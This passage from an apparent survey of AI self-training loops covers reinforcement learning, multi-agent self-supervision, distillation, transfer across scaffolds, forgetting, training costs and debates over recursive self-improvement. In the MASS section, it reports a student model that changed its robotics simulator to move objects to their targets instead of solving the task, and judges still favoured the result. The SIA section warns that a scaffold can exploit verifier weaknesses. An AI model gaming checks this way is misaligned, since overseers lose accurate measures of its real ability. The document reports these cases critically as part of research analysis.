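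A little outside help can also start a loop on problems where every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* uses a teacher's guidance on a few problems near the edge of the base model's ability, until some attempts succeed and ordinary reinforcement learning can take over. This improved pass@256 more consistently than reinforcement learning alone, but the teacher supplied part of what the model learned.

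Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *BroRL* that ProRL levelled off after about 3,000 training steps. They continued training from that point with either the usual 16 attempts per problem or 512. A solution with a 0.1% chance of appearing in a single attempt has a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts and a 40% chance in 512.

More attempts also protect correct answers that the model rarely gives. In Liu and colleagues' simplified analysis of one training step, rewarding sampled correct answers and penalising sampled wrong ones always raises the total probability of being correct, but correct answers missing from the sample can still lose probability. The possible effect of missing an answer with probability p is proportional to p²(1 − p)^N on average, where N is the number of attempts. For p = 1%, increasing N from 16 to 512 makes this effect almost 150 times smaller.

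| | Math | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL after 3,000 steps | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 134 more hours with 16 attempts per problem | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 123 more hours with 512 attempts per problem | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |

Wider exploration restarted progress, but the gains were small. In a separate comparison at equal compute, covering more than 10,000 individual results, wider exploration scored 0.33 percentage points higher than 16 attempts. The difference was statistically significant, and Liu and colleagues consider a small gain meaningful for a model that had already trained for so long.

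### Multi-agent self-supervision

In *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model redesigns part of its own scaffold before each round of training. In their method, MASS, Qwen3.6-27B solves the tasks, judges the results and writes the workflow, a plan for a team of copies of itself. The workflow specifies each copy's role and instructions, what it must report back, and the order in which a main agent calls the copies.

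Each cycle has two stages. In the first, the model runs a workflow on a training task, compares the result with its best so far, and uses its own criticism to write the next workflow. In the second, it runs the best workflow 18 times and ranks the results against one another. The top 15 runs become training data. Lee and colleagues remove the workflow from the main agent's prompt in these examples, as in context distillation. In the next cycle, the improved model runs the workflows, compares the results and writes new workflows.

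The training tasks were research-programming projects in finance, pharmacy and robotics. For one of the nine tasks, the model never found a workflow that beat the reference result, and one run on another task ended early. That left 119 runs from eight tasks. No stronger model judged or demonstrated solutions for the training data, but GPT-5.5 wrote the tasks, and fixed instructions required the main agent to leave all the coding to its team.

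GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 compared the models' work on three tasks, one from each field, that had supplied no training data. The models received no workflow for these tasks.

| | Base model | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the base model | – | 53.9% | 69.9% |
| Agreement of the model's judgments with the outside judges | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Runs in which the model delegated work without being told to | 1 of 110 | 48 of 110 | 87 of 110 |

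The second cycle produced a larger gain than the first. Its model won 60.8% of comparisons with the first cycle's model, which had won 53.9% against the base model. But three tasks are too few to establish a trend. The first cycle's whole advantage came from the robotics task, where its model won 68.3% of comparisons. It won 48.3% on the finance task and 45.0% on the pharmacy task.

Qwen3.6-27B also became better at improving itself. Its judgments improved even though Lee and colleagues trained it only on task-solving runs. In Sun and colleagues' equations, gains can grow only if judging improves faster than answering, which seemed unlikely for a model trained on answers alone. Most of the improvement in judging came in the first cycle, so it may not continue.

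Better workflows may matter more than a better evaluator. When the researchers replaced only the evaluator with GPT-5.5, the search improved less than when they replaced both the evaluator and the workflow writer. To test whether training had improved workflow writing, they had the base model carry out workflows written by the first cycle's model. It won 64% of comparisons against the base model using its own workflows. Because the base model did the work in both cases, the advantage came from the workflows. This is direct evidence that training improved the part of the loop that produces improvements, although eight of the 12 tasks in the comparison had supplied training data.

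Training also improved the model's use of a given workflow. When both models used the new workflows, the first cycle's model won 71% of comparisons with the base model (A[M₁] against A[M₀]), which supported running another round. The student alone still had much to learn, since it won only 17.3% of comparisons with the workflow-guided teacher's best runs.

Much of the first gain seems to have come from learning to delegate without being asked. Across 11 tasks, including the eight used for training, the model from the first cycle won 62.4% of comparisons with no extra instructions. When both models received the same general instruction to form a team, its win rate fell to 53.5%.

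Results on public benchmarks were more mixed. MLR-Bench and AstaBench cover whole research projects, ScienceAgentBench and DSBench cover data analysis, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 covers command-line work.

| Benchmark | Base model | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 28.8% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
| MLR-Bench (score out of 10) | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench, hard tasks (0 to 1) | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
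| DSBench (normalised score) | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |

The first four scores rose over two cycles, and the score per output token on those benchmarks was 1.2 to 1.6 times the base model's. The two software benchmarks fell slightly, by amounts close to the variation between trials. The MLR-Bench score rose because the model delivered more papers, 50 of 60 after two cycles compared with 31 before training. The average score of the delivered papers fell from 3.07 to 2.88. AstaBench showed the same pattern. None of the MLR-Bench runs used delegation, so better teamwork cannot explain that gain.

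Model judges add further uncertainty. In one robotics run, the student's simulated robot failed to push objects to their targets, so the student changed the simulator to move the objects there directly. Five of six judgments still favored its work over the base model's. Lee and colleagues also ran only two cycles, so they have not shown that the gains from MASS can keep growing.

### A new self-teacher each round

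*LoOPSD* builds a new teacher each round by searching the updated model for the best block of layers to loop (run twice). The table compares the first round with the final model, which was trained for up to ten rounds. SVAMP and GSM8K contain math word problems, and ProofWriter tests logical reasoning.

| | Base model | After one round | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-1.7B | 42.3% | 78.1% | 79.6% |
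| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 75.0% | 84.4% | 89.8% |
| ProofWriter, Qwen3-1.7B | 42.5% | 42.1% | 56.2% |
| ProofWriter, Qwen3-4B | 63.3% | 68.0% | 76.4% |
| SVAMP, Qwen3-4B | 87.3% | 90.3% | 88.7% |

On GSM8K, the gains mostly shrank after the first round, but on ProofWriter, later rounds together added more than the first. On SVAMP, the 4B model later lost part of its first gain.

Renewing the teacher helped in a longer comparison. Limited to 128 tokens for reasoning, Qwen3-4B scored 33.8% on GSM8K after one round and 50.9% after six. A control model with the same number of training updates but no looped layers in its teacher scored 26.4%.

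Part of the improvement may come from learning to reason more briefly. The results in the table were measured with a limit of 400 tokens of reasoning, and the base models often need nearly all of them. On GSM8K, Qwen3-1.7B reached 76.7% after one round of learning from an ordinary copy of itself that was told to be concise, almost as high as after one round with a looped teacher. These gains are therefore weak evidence of how the models would perform without a tight limit.

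### Changing the scaffold, then the weights

Training the weights can also restart progress after changes to the scaffold stop helping. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to improve an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. After each step, Claude chose whether to rewrite the scaffold or train the agent's weights. In all three reported tasks, it changed the scaffold until progress stalled and then switched to training.

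| | Starting scaffold | Best scaffold, original weights | After training the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying Chinese criminal charges | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Running time of a graphics-chip program | About 14,300 µs | 12,483 µs | 1,017 µs |
| Restoring missing gene-activity data (0 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The graphics-chip task resembles evolutionary program search, in which a system proposes many versions of a program and builds on those that score best. Such systems usually leave the model's weights fixed. In SIA, the model trained on its own attempts, with each attempt counted in proportion to e^(r/β), where r is the program's score and β controls how strongly training favours the best programs. With β = 0.5, a program scoring 1.4 counts about 13 times as much as one scoring 0.1. This lets the model learn from a few fast programs even when most attempts fail.

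The size of that gain is uncertain. *SIA* reports that training cut the running time by 92% compared with the best scaffold alone, but *SIA-W*, an abstract on the same work for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports a 19% cut. For the legal task, *SIA* reports a gain of 20 points and *SIA-W* reports 16. Hebbar and colleagues write that the legal agent's training attempts ran on the test cases, so its final score may partly reflect fitting to those cases.

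In the gene-activity task, training led the model to add two lines of code that rounded its estimates to whole numbers and removed negative ones. A scaffold could easily have included those lines, so this example shows only that the scaffold search hadn't found them. It doesn't support Hebbar and colleagues' argument that training gives a model knowledge that no scaffold edit can supply.

The scaffold gains had levelled off in every task, and training the model produced a new improvement each time. But each result covers only one switch from changing the scaffold to training the model, so the experiments don't show that a trained model makes the next round of scaffold changes more productive. Hebbar and colleagues also warn that both kinds of change optimise against the same verifier. The scaffold can exploit the verifier's weaknesses, and the model then trains on the results.

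## Transfer to other tasks, tools and domains

Self-training loops work best where a program can check the result, but much of the work of improving an AI system can't be checked this way. Suppose a research project succeeds only if the model chooses a worthwhile experiment, which it does half the time, and then programs it correctly, which it does 60% of the time. The model then succeeds on 30% of its projects. If a loop raises the rate of correct programming to 90% and changes nothing else, the model succeeds on 45%, and even perfect programming would bring it only to 50%. Training on programming can raise the success rate further only if it also makes the model better at choosing experiments.

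A trained model's gains might transfer to new tasks in the same scaffold, to a different scaffold or set of tools, or to another domain. Tests on held-out tasks usually measure only the first of these, and even then the gains can be smaller than on practised tasks. For example, Gou and colleagues' student model improved far less on new software tasks than on those it had practised.

A model trained on a scaffold's outputs may learn skills that could be useful almost anywhere, such as planning, checking its own work and recovering from errors, along with habits specific to the scaffold, such as using its command formats, following a fixed order of steps and waiting for a checker to report mistakes. A model that has internalized its reasoning steps can also lose accuracy when the inputs differ from its training data, even within a single task.

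### Coding agents in an unfamiliar scaffold

In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran four fine-tuned coding models and their base models in four scaffolds. SWE-Lego, SERA and Nex-N1 started from Qwen3-32B, and Nebius's model started from Qwen3-30B-A3B. One of the scaffolds, OpenHands, is the usual source of public training runs. Two others, Claude Code and OpenCode, have a separate planning phase. The fourth, mini-swe-agent, is about 100 lines of code and gives the model only a command line. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks each model solved in one attempt.

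| | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

Much of the gain from fine-tuning carried over to other scaffolds, though unevenly. The fine-tuned models beat their base models in 15 of the 16 comparisons, with an average lead of 23.7 points in OpenHands, 19.5 in Claude Code, 15.5 in mini-swe-agent and 5.9 in OpenCode. Thangarajah and colleagues emphasise how far the fine-tuned models' scores fall outside their usual scaffold, but the base model Qwen3-32B also loses nearly three quarters of its score between OpenHands and mini-swe-agent. The fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores come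 from earlier reports, so differences in testing may account for some of their drop.

The one exception is SWE-Lego in OpenCode. It wrote commands in a format OpenCode could not read, so most of its runs contained no usable action. Its score there is therefore a poor measure of its ability to find and fix bugs.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) measures how well models follow command formats separately from their programming skill. GLM-4.7 followed the required format every time in one of five coding environments and never in another, yet it solved 70% to 74% of SWE-bench Verified in three standard scaffolds. Training the Qwen model on more formats, with the same amount of data, raised its score on that benchmark. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also attributes its model's good performance across scaffolds to varied environments and tool formats. But variety does not guarantee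 transfer, since Nex-N1 was trained on several formats and still scored only about half as well in OpenCode as in OpenHands.

Training inside a scaffold can also make a model perform worse outside it. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) compared two Qwen2.5-Coder models with versions trained as agents in the SWE-agent scaffold. The task was to write a missing function in a large project. Agent training raised the seven-billion-parameter model's score inside the scaffold from 0 to 24.5 but lowered its score without the scaffold from 52.9 to 5.9. The 32-billion-parameter model improved both inside the scaffold, from 8.6 to 39.6, and without it, from 64.1 to 66.6. Agent training seems to have replaced the smaller model's original way of working, which the larger model kept.

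A trained model can also perform worse in a new role. Cai and colleagues took a Qwen3-8B model that had learned to answer whole questions by searching and used it as a sub-agent that received one small query at a time. A model judge scored the full system at 54.6, compared with 57.5 when the sub-agent was a Qwen3-8B without this training, although exact-match accuracy rose slightly. They suggest that the trained searcher kept planning and searching beyond the query it received. By contrast, a smaller model trained as a sub-agent kept its gain when they replaced the main agent with a different model.

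### Separating skills from conventions

A fair test of transfer runs both the base model and the student in the training scaffold A and a new scaffold B. The share of the gain that carries over is

(B[M₁] − B[M₀]) / (A[M₁] − A[M₀])

Comparing the student's two scores alone would confuse a loss of skill with a scaffold that is harder for every model.

Thangarajah and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. They trained it on 576 successful Claude Code runs in which another model, GLM-4.7, wrote a plan and then carried it out.

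| | Base model | Student | Gain | Gain when both plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (training scaffold) | 42.8% | 52.8% | 10.0 | 7.6 |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.6% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4% | 39.2% | 3.8 | 5.2 |

Without a planning turn, 16% of the gain carried over to OpenCode and 38% to mini-swe-agent. The paper reports larger headline gains for these scaffolds, 3.4 and 7.0 points, because it compares a student that plans first with a base model that does not. A gain of 1.6 points on 500 tasks means only eight more tasks solved.

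Thangarajah and colleagues argue that the student learned to plan. Their best evidence is a second student, trained only on the planning phase, that still solved 53.8% of tasks in Claude Code without writing a plan. But GLM-4.7 also explored the codebase during that phase, so the student may have learned to explore, or just to use Claude Code's tools. A student trained only on the execution phase would have helped separate these explanations.

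Other measurements can help narrow down the cause of a drop in performance. Counting the commands that a scaffold rejects shows how much of the drop comes from formatting. Removing the checker's feedback shows whether the student still tests its work unprompted. A researcher can also give the base model and the student the same few examples from the new scaffold. If the student learns much faster than the base model, it already had useful skills and lacked only the new scaffold's conventions.

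### Kimi-Dev: from a fixed workflow to a free agent

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the last of these tests in *Kimi-Dev*. They first trained a 72-billion-parameter model to play two roles in a fixed workflow. The bug fixer finds and edits the faulty file, and the test writer finds the right test file and adds a test that reproduces the bug.

Training began with about 150 billion tokens, largely from GitHub issues and code changes. The model then learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and finally went through reinforcement learning on code edits, with test results as the reward. It solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one patch and one test per issue. With 40 patches and 40 tests per issue, the workflow used the test results to choose the best patch, and the score rose to 60.4%.

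The team then fine-tuned this model on 5,016 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in SWE-agent, where the model decides its own next step. The resulting agent solved 48.6% of tasks in one attempt. To isolate the effect of the workflow training, the team used the same runs to fine-tune the original Qwen2.5-72B model and versions saved after each stage of training. The fully trained version needed only about 100 runs to match the original model's performance with all 5,016.

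Without training on any of these runs, however, the version that had gone through reinforcement learning did worse in SWE-agent than the version saved just before it. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had become too specialized to the workflow's format. Its skills showed only after it had learned SWE-agent's conventions.

They also checked each agent's work when it first finished editing, before it ran its tests again. Over three attempts at each of 500 tasks, the agent built on the original model had 484 correct fixes at that point and gained 94 more by the end. The agent built on the fully trained model had 605 and gained 113. It therefore finished with 140 more correct fixes than the first agent, a lead of 121 from the first round of editing and 19 from later testing and revision. The ability to find and fix bugs clearly transferred, but the evidence is weaker for checking and recovery.

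Reinforcement learning may have contributed only a little to this. The version saved after the first stage roughly caught up with the later ones after training on about 200 SWE-agent runs. That first stage also included synthetic examples of reasoning and agent interactions, so the model already had some training in free-form work.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Mathematics is convenient for testing transfer between domains because its answers are easy to check and many other subjects also need careful reasoning. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, and the other learned by GRPO from its own attempts. The table shows averages over four benchmarks of each kind.

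| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The paper gives 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning tasks, but the four scores average 51.0. The student trained by imitation lost more than half of its ability on tasks needing little reasoning, which included following instructions and answering questions in a conversation.

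Its gain on other reasoning tasks came almost entirely from one planning benchmark, where its score rose from 10.7 to 68.6. On the other three benchmarks, which cover science, programming and medicine, it gained about one point on average, while reinforcement learning gained nearly ten.

This comparison changes more than one thing at once, since the imitation student copied another model and learned from less data, while the other student used its own outputs. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning typically makes several attempts per problem, whereas imitation often uses one solution. In their experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average over 12 general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and imitation with one correct solution per problem did worse.

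Hou and colleagues then gave the imitation student as many solutions as reinforcement learning had used, about 39,000 correct ones and 98,000 with wrong final answers. The student did about as well on the general tests as the model trained with reinforcement learning. The larger dataset contained more of the rarer solution methods, and the student used them more often there. Filtering that keeps only a few typical solutions may therefore limit transfer as well as variety.

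The best mixture in that experiment took 90% of its solutions from the model already trained with reinforcement learning, and training on that mixture worked better than reinforcement learning itself. Imitation can evidently pass on general skills, but here it relied on reinforcement learning to find most of the solutions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) also reports that imitation can match or beat reinforcement learning with suitable data.

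The kind of solutions a model trains on also matters. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained only on the shortest correct paths do not learn to backtrack, while models trained with reinforcement learning do. Conclusions about transfer can also depend on how long training lasts. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues found that performance in other domains first fell and then recovered as imitation continued. Reasoning improved in their experiments, but safety got worse.

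Some apparent transfer and forgetting probably comes from changes in how models format their answers. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, so guessing scores about 10%. One student model that Hou and colleagues trained by imitation scored 1.1%, which suggests that the scoring program could not read most of its answers. The base model scored 9.2% and the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7%, but part of that rise may also come from giving answers in a readable form. Rescoring the answers by hand, or with a more flexible program, would show whether a model had lost knowledge or had only stopped using the expected format.

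### Why training on fresh outputs forgets less

A training loop can be useful even if its gains don't transfer to other tasks, but it may undo its own progress if it weakens the model's other skills. Two cycles of MASS, for instance, raised scores on research benchmarks, while scores on two software benchmarks fell slightly.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose that a model forgets more the further training moves its outputs from the base model's. They illustrate this with a small network that sees a handwritten digit and is correct if it names any digit of the same parity. Suppose it sees a 4 and answers 4 with probability 0.6, 2 with probability 0.1 and 7 with probability 0.3. Removing the wrong answer and rescaling the others raises the probability of 4 to 0.86 and of 2 to 0.14. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is −log 0.7, or 0.36. A teacher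 that always answers 2 is just as correct, but copying it gives a divergence of −log 0.1, or 2.30.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the changes to a model that make every answer right, keeping only its accepted outputs is the smallest as measured by KL divergence. The KL divergence between the base and trained models in the opposite direction, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in language models.

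Another experiment tested whether models forget less under reinforcement learning because they learn from failures. A version of reinforcement learning that used only the model's own fresh correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. An imitation method that also used wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as ordinary imitation. Fresh samples therefore seem to matter more than failures, which is encouraging for self-training loops that discard failed attempts.

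In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions. Training it to copy a 70-billion-parameter model raised its score on the target task by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5. GRPO raised the target score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. In related runs, training on correct answers the model had produced before training began also caused severe forgetting, but collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented it. Several small rounds may therefore preserve old skills better than one large round from the base model, even if both teach the target task equally well. Chen and colleagues also found cases where KL divergence did not predict forgetting.

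Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the forgetting comes from the training settings. In the same general-knowledge test, they found settings at which imitation matched GRPO's gain with almost no loss elsewhere. On a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by one point on the new task but preserved 9.3 points on old ones. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but their model learned too little. Joshi and colleagues' smaller batches, which allow more updates, may explain the difference.

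On-policy self-distillation was less sensitive to these choices, but it too could cause severe forgetting when Joshi and colleagues tuned it only for the new task. Training on fresh outputs makes forgetting easier to avoid, but developers still have to test old skills in every round.

### Combining specialists in one model

Developers can also train a separate specialist for each domain and distil them into one student. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes five specialists, in software engineering, general agent tasks, terminal use, web programming and general knowledge. On each task, the student learns by on-policy distillation from the specialist in that domain. Qwen3-Coder-Next similarly combines four specialists trained from the same starting model.

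Simpler ways of combining specialists include averaging their weights or fine-tuning one model on each domain in turn. According to the KAT-Coder report, these often produce a "see-saw effect", in which improving performance in one domain worsens it in another. But the advantage of on-policy distillation may be modest. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which merging weights recovered most of the specialists' gains and well-tuned imitation did as well as on-policy distillation.

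Training on the specialists' domains can also erode the student's skills in areas that no specialist covers. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes this problem and NVIDIA's remedy for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which was to use an earlier version of the student as the teacher in those areas.

Developers can run a separate training loop for a specialist in each domain where they have a good verifier, then combine the specialists into one model that starts the next round with all their skills. In domains without a good verifier, the earlier version of the student can only preserve existing ability. For example, if no verifier can identify which experiments are worth running, no specialist can learn to choose them from checked results, and the student's choices will improve only if skills from other domains carry over.

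## The loop inside frontier AI development

Several leading developers have reported training new models on the outputs of earlier ones. They have published much less about what share of their strongest models' progress came from this practice. AI-written code, more computation and better algorithms could also explain much of that progress.

### What laboratories disclose

Chinese developers have published the most detail. DeepSeek retrained its base model on about 600,000 reasoning solutions written by an earlier stage of DeepSeek-R1. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen3 describes using the previous generation of Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of pretraining text, including textbooks, questions with answers, and code.

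Alibaba also trained its smaller Qwen3 models on the outputs of larger ones. On-policy distillation brought the eight-billion-parameter model to 74.4% on the 2024 AIME in 1,800 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Reinforcement learning from the same starting point took 17,920 GPU-hours and reached 67.6%. These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher. Reports from 2026, such as those on KAT-Coder and Nemotron 3 Ultra, describe merging specialist models into one student model.

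American laboratories describe their data in more general terms. OpenAI's report on its open-weight gpt-oss models describes the pretraining data as a text-only dataset with trillions of tokens. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 says the family's smaller models learned from a larger model's next-token probabilities, which is distillation but involves no scaffold. Anthropic's system cards list internally generated data among the company's training sources but do not give its share of the total. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says the company has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

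None of these American documents gives the share of training examples that came from earlier models working in scaffolds, or the number of rounds the developer ran. They also don't compare the new model with its predecessor in the same scaffold, which would show whether another round was likely to help.

### When a round pays for itself

Let G be the cost of generating the data, T the cost of training and s the saving each time someone uses the student instead of the scaffolded teacher. A round pays for itself once the number of uses exceeds

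(G + T) / s

Suppose the teacher costs $2.00 per task and the student $0.50. If half of the teacher's attempts succeed, collecting 50,000 accepted runs takes 100,000 attempts and costs $200,000. If training costs another $100,000, the developer breaks even after the student has done 200,000 tasks.

This assumes that the student's work is as good as the teacher's. If the student's failure rate is 15 percentage points higher and each failure costs the user $10, the extra failures cost an average of $1.50 per use and cancel the whole saving.

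Later rounds may cost more because the model seldom solves the tasks it has not yet mastered, so each accepted run takes more attempts. The remaining saving also shrinks. The table continues the example with invented numbers, still assuming $2.00 per attempt and 50,000 accepted runs.

| | Success rate on the remaining tasks | Cost of data | Cost of training | Further saving per use | Uses needed to break even |
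|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 50% | $200,000 | $100,000 | $1.50 | 200,000 |
| Round 2 | 20% | $500,000 | $100,000 | $0.30 | 2 million |
| Round 3 | 5% | $2,000,000 | $100,000 | $0.10 | 21 million |

A service that handles three million such tasks a day would recover the cost of the first round in under two hours and the third in a week. A company with a few thousand tasks a day might never recover the cost of the third.

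Real costs could rise faster than this, since harder tasks need longer runs and new environments and tests. They could rise more slowly, because a better student may need fewer calls per attempt. The formula also leaves out the benefit of a model that can do something new or produce better data for its successor, which may matter more to a leading laboratory than cheaper answers.

The size of the training budget sets another limit. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the length of tasks AI agents can complete, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total budget by only 9% if it starts at 1% of the budget, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if it starts at half. The same arithmetic applies to generating data for distillation.

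### The case that the loop drives progress

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued in January 2025 that much of the purpose of a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 was to produce training data for the next one. Every problem o1 solved could become a training example for o3. If o1 found the answer only after many dead ends, OpenAI could remove the dead ends and train o3 to reach the answer more directly.

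On this view, laboratories would do most of their search computation internally, and customers would mainly use smaller models trained on the results. A laboratory might keep its strongest model private and use it to train others. Branwen compared the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 with the steady rise in AlphaGo's Elo ratings.

DeepSeek's published recipe shows that developers do something like this, but not that data from earlier models matters more than fresh reinforcement learning or a better base model. Removing dead ends from the training data can also hurt performance, as it did on the number puzzles Gandhi and colleagues used.

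The loop has a larger part in *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, thousands of copies of a model work on AI research at a fictional company called OpenBrain in early 2027. They help make iterated distillation and amplification, the cycle Christiano proposed, work much better, and the result is a superhuman programmer.

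Kokotajlo and his co-authors acknowledge that this kind of training had so far relied on tasks with checkable answers, such as math and code. In their scenario, it spreads to other work because models become good enough at judging things like the quality of a finished product. Their argument depends heavily on that step. Song and colleagues found that the benefit of a model's own judgments disappeared within a few rounds. In the MASS experiment, the model's judgments improved, but over only two cycles.

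*AI 2027* supports its claim that such self-improvement had already had minor successes by linking to a 2018 paper in which Christiano and colleagues tested small networks on five algorithmic tasks. That is weak support for a claim about general intelligence. The loop is only one of the things that speed up OpenBrain. In the scenario, the company also builds data centres that can train a model with 10²⁸ operations, ten times as many as its latest public model used.

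### The case that it is one input among several

Sceptics accept that models can learn from their own checked outputs but doubt that this is enough to advance AI research as a whole. In a September 2026 survey, Wu, Xu and colleagues found no reliably accelerating self-improvement and identified the main constraints as the quality of feedback, interactions between updates, and independent validation. Updates interacted in Tian and colleagues' travel-planning experiment, where the improved harness stopped helping the larger model after training.

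Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that training with verifiable rewards explains the recent gains in code and mathematics, and that these gains need not extend to the other abilities a model would need to improve itself. He cites a study from summer 2026 that gave AI agents the research questions behind unpublished conference submissions and had the human researchers grade the results. The agents could set up experiments, but they used feedback poorly and persisted with approaches that had clearly failed. A programming verifier would not correct either weakness. Newer models may do better, but the study is closer to real research than benchmarks with answer keys are.

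Humans therefore still provide direction. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) think full self-improvement may take time. They want developers to train models specifically to do research with people, which they consider more achievable and safer.

Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers it plausible that a shortage of computation for experiments will slow progress later, even if it has not done so yet.

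Better data can also come from sources other than a model's own outputs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The data improved through collecting more web text and filtering it better, so the result supports the importance of data but not of the loop in particular.

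### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on research speed at a leading laboratory comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

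The public part of the estimate uses AECI, an index that combines many benchmark scores. Its growth sped up from about 15 points a year to 29, or 1.9 times as fast. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, or roughly 11 of the 14 extra points. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration.

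These figures can't be used to isolate the gains from training models on the outputs of their own scaffolds. A model can contribute to its successor by writing training code, running experiments, proposing algorithms or producing training data, and METR's 80% isn't broken down by type of contribution. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) points out that the assessment gives no figures for individual stages of training. METR saw data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

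The evidence on AI-written code is more direct, but it measures an input to research rather than how much that code improved the next model. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were each contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents at least doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree.

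Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% is too high because it gives AI credit for extra computation. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (computation for research)^0.45

If only labour increases, it takes 3.5 times as much labour to double the speed of progress. If computation for experiments grows by the same factor as labour, doubling both is enough. Tadepalli reasons that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand this computation as AI made its researchers more productive. Allowing for that brings AI's share below half. METR's finding about training computation doesn't settle the matter, because experiments use computation too.

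Another explanation would attribute more of the acceleration to the loop. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observed in late 2026 that OpenAI's models had also begun to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and coding agents were still weak. Anthropic's models did not speed up this way until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. Since reinforcement learning trains a model on its own checked attempts, the acceleration would then come largely from a process similar to the basic cycle. It might also be a one-time gain, since OpenAI's progress held steady at the faster rate.

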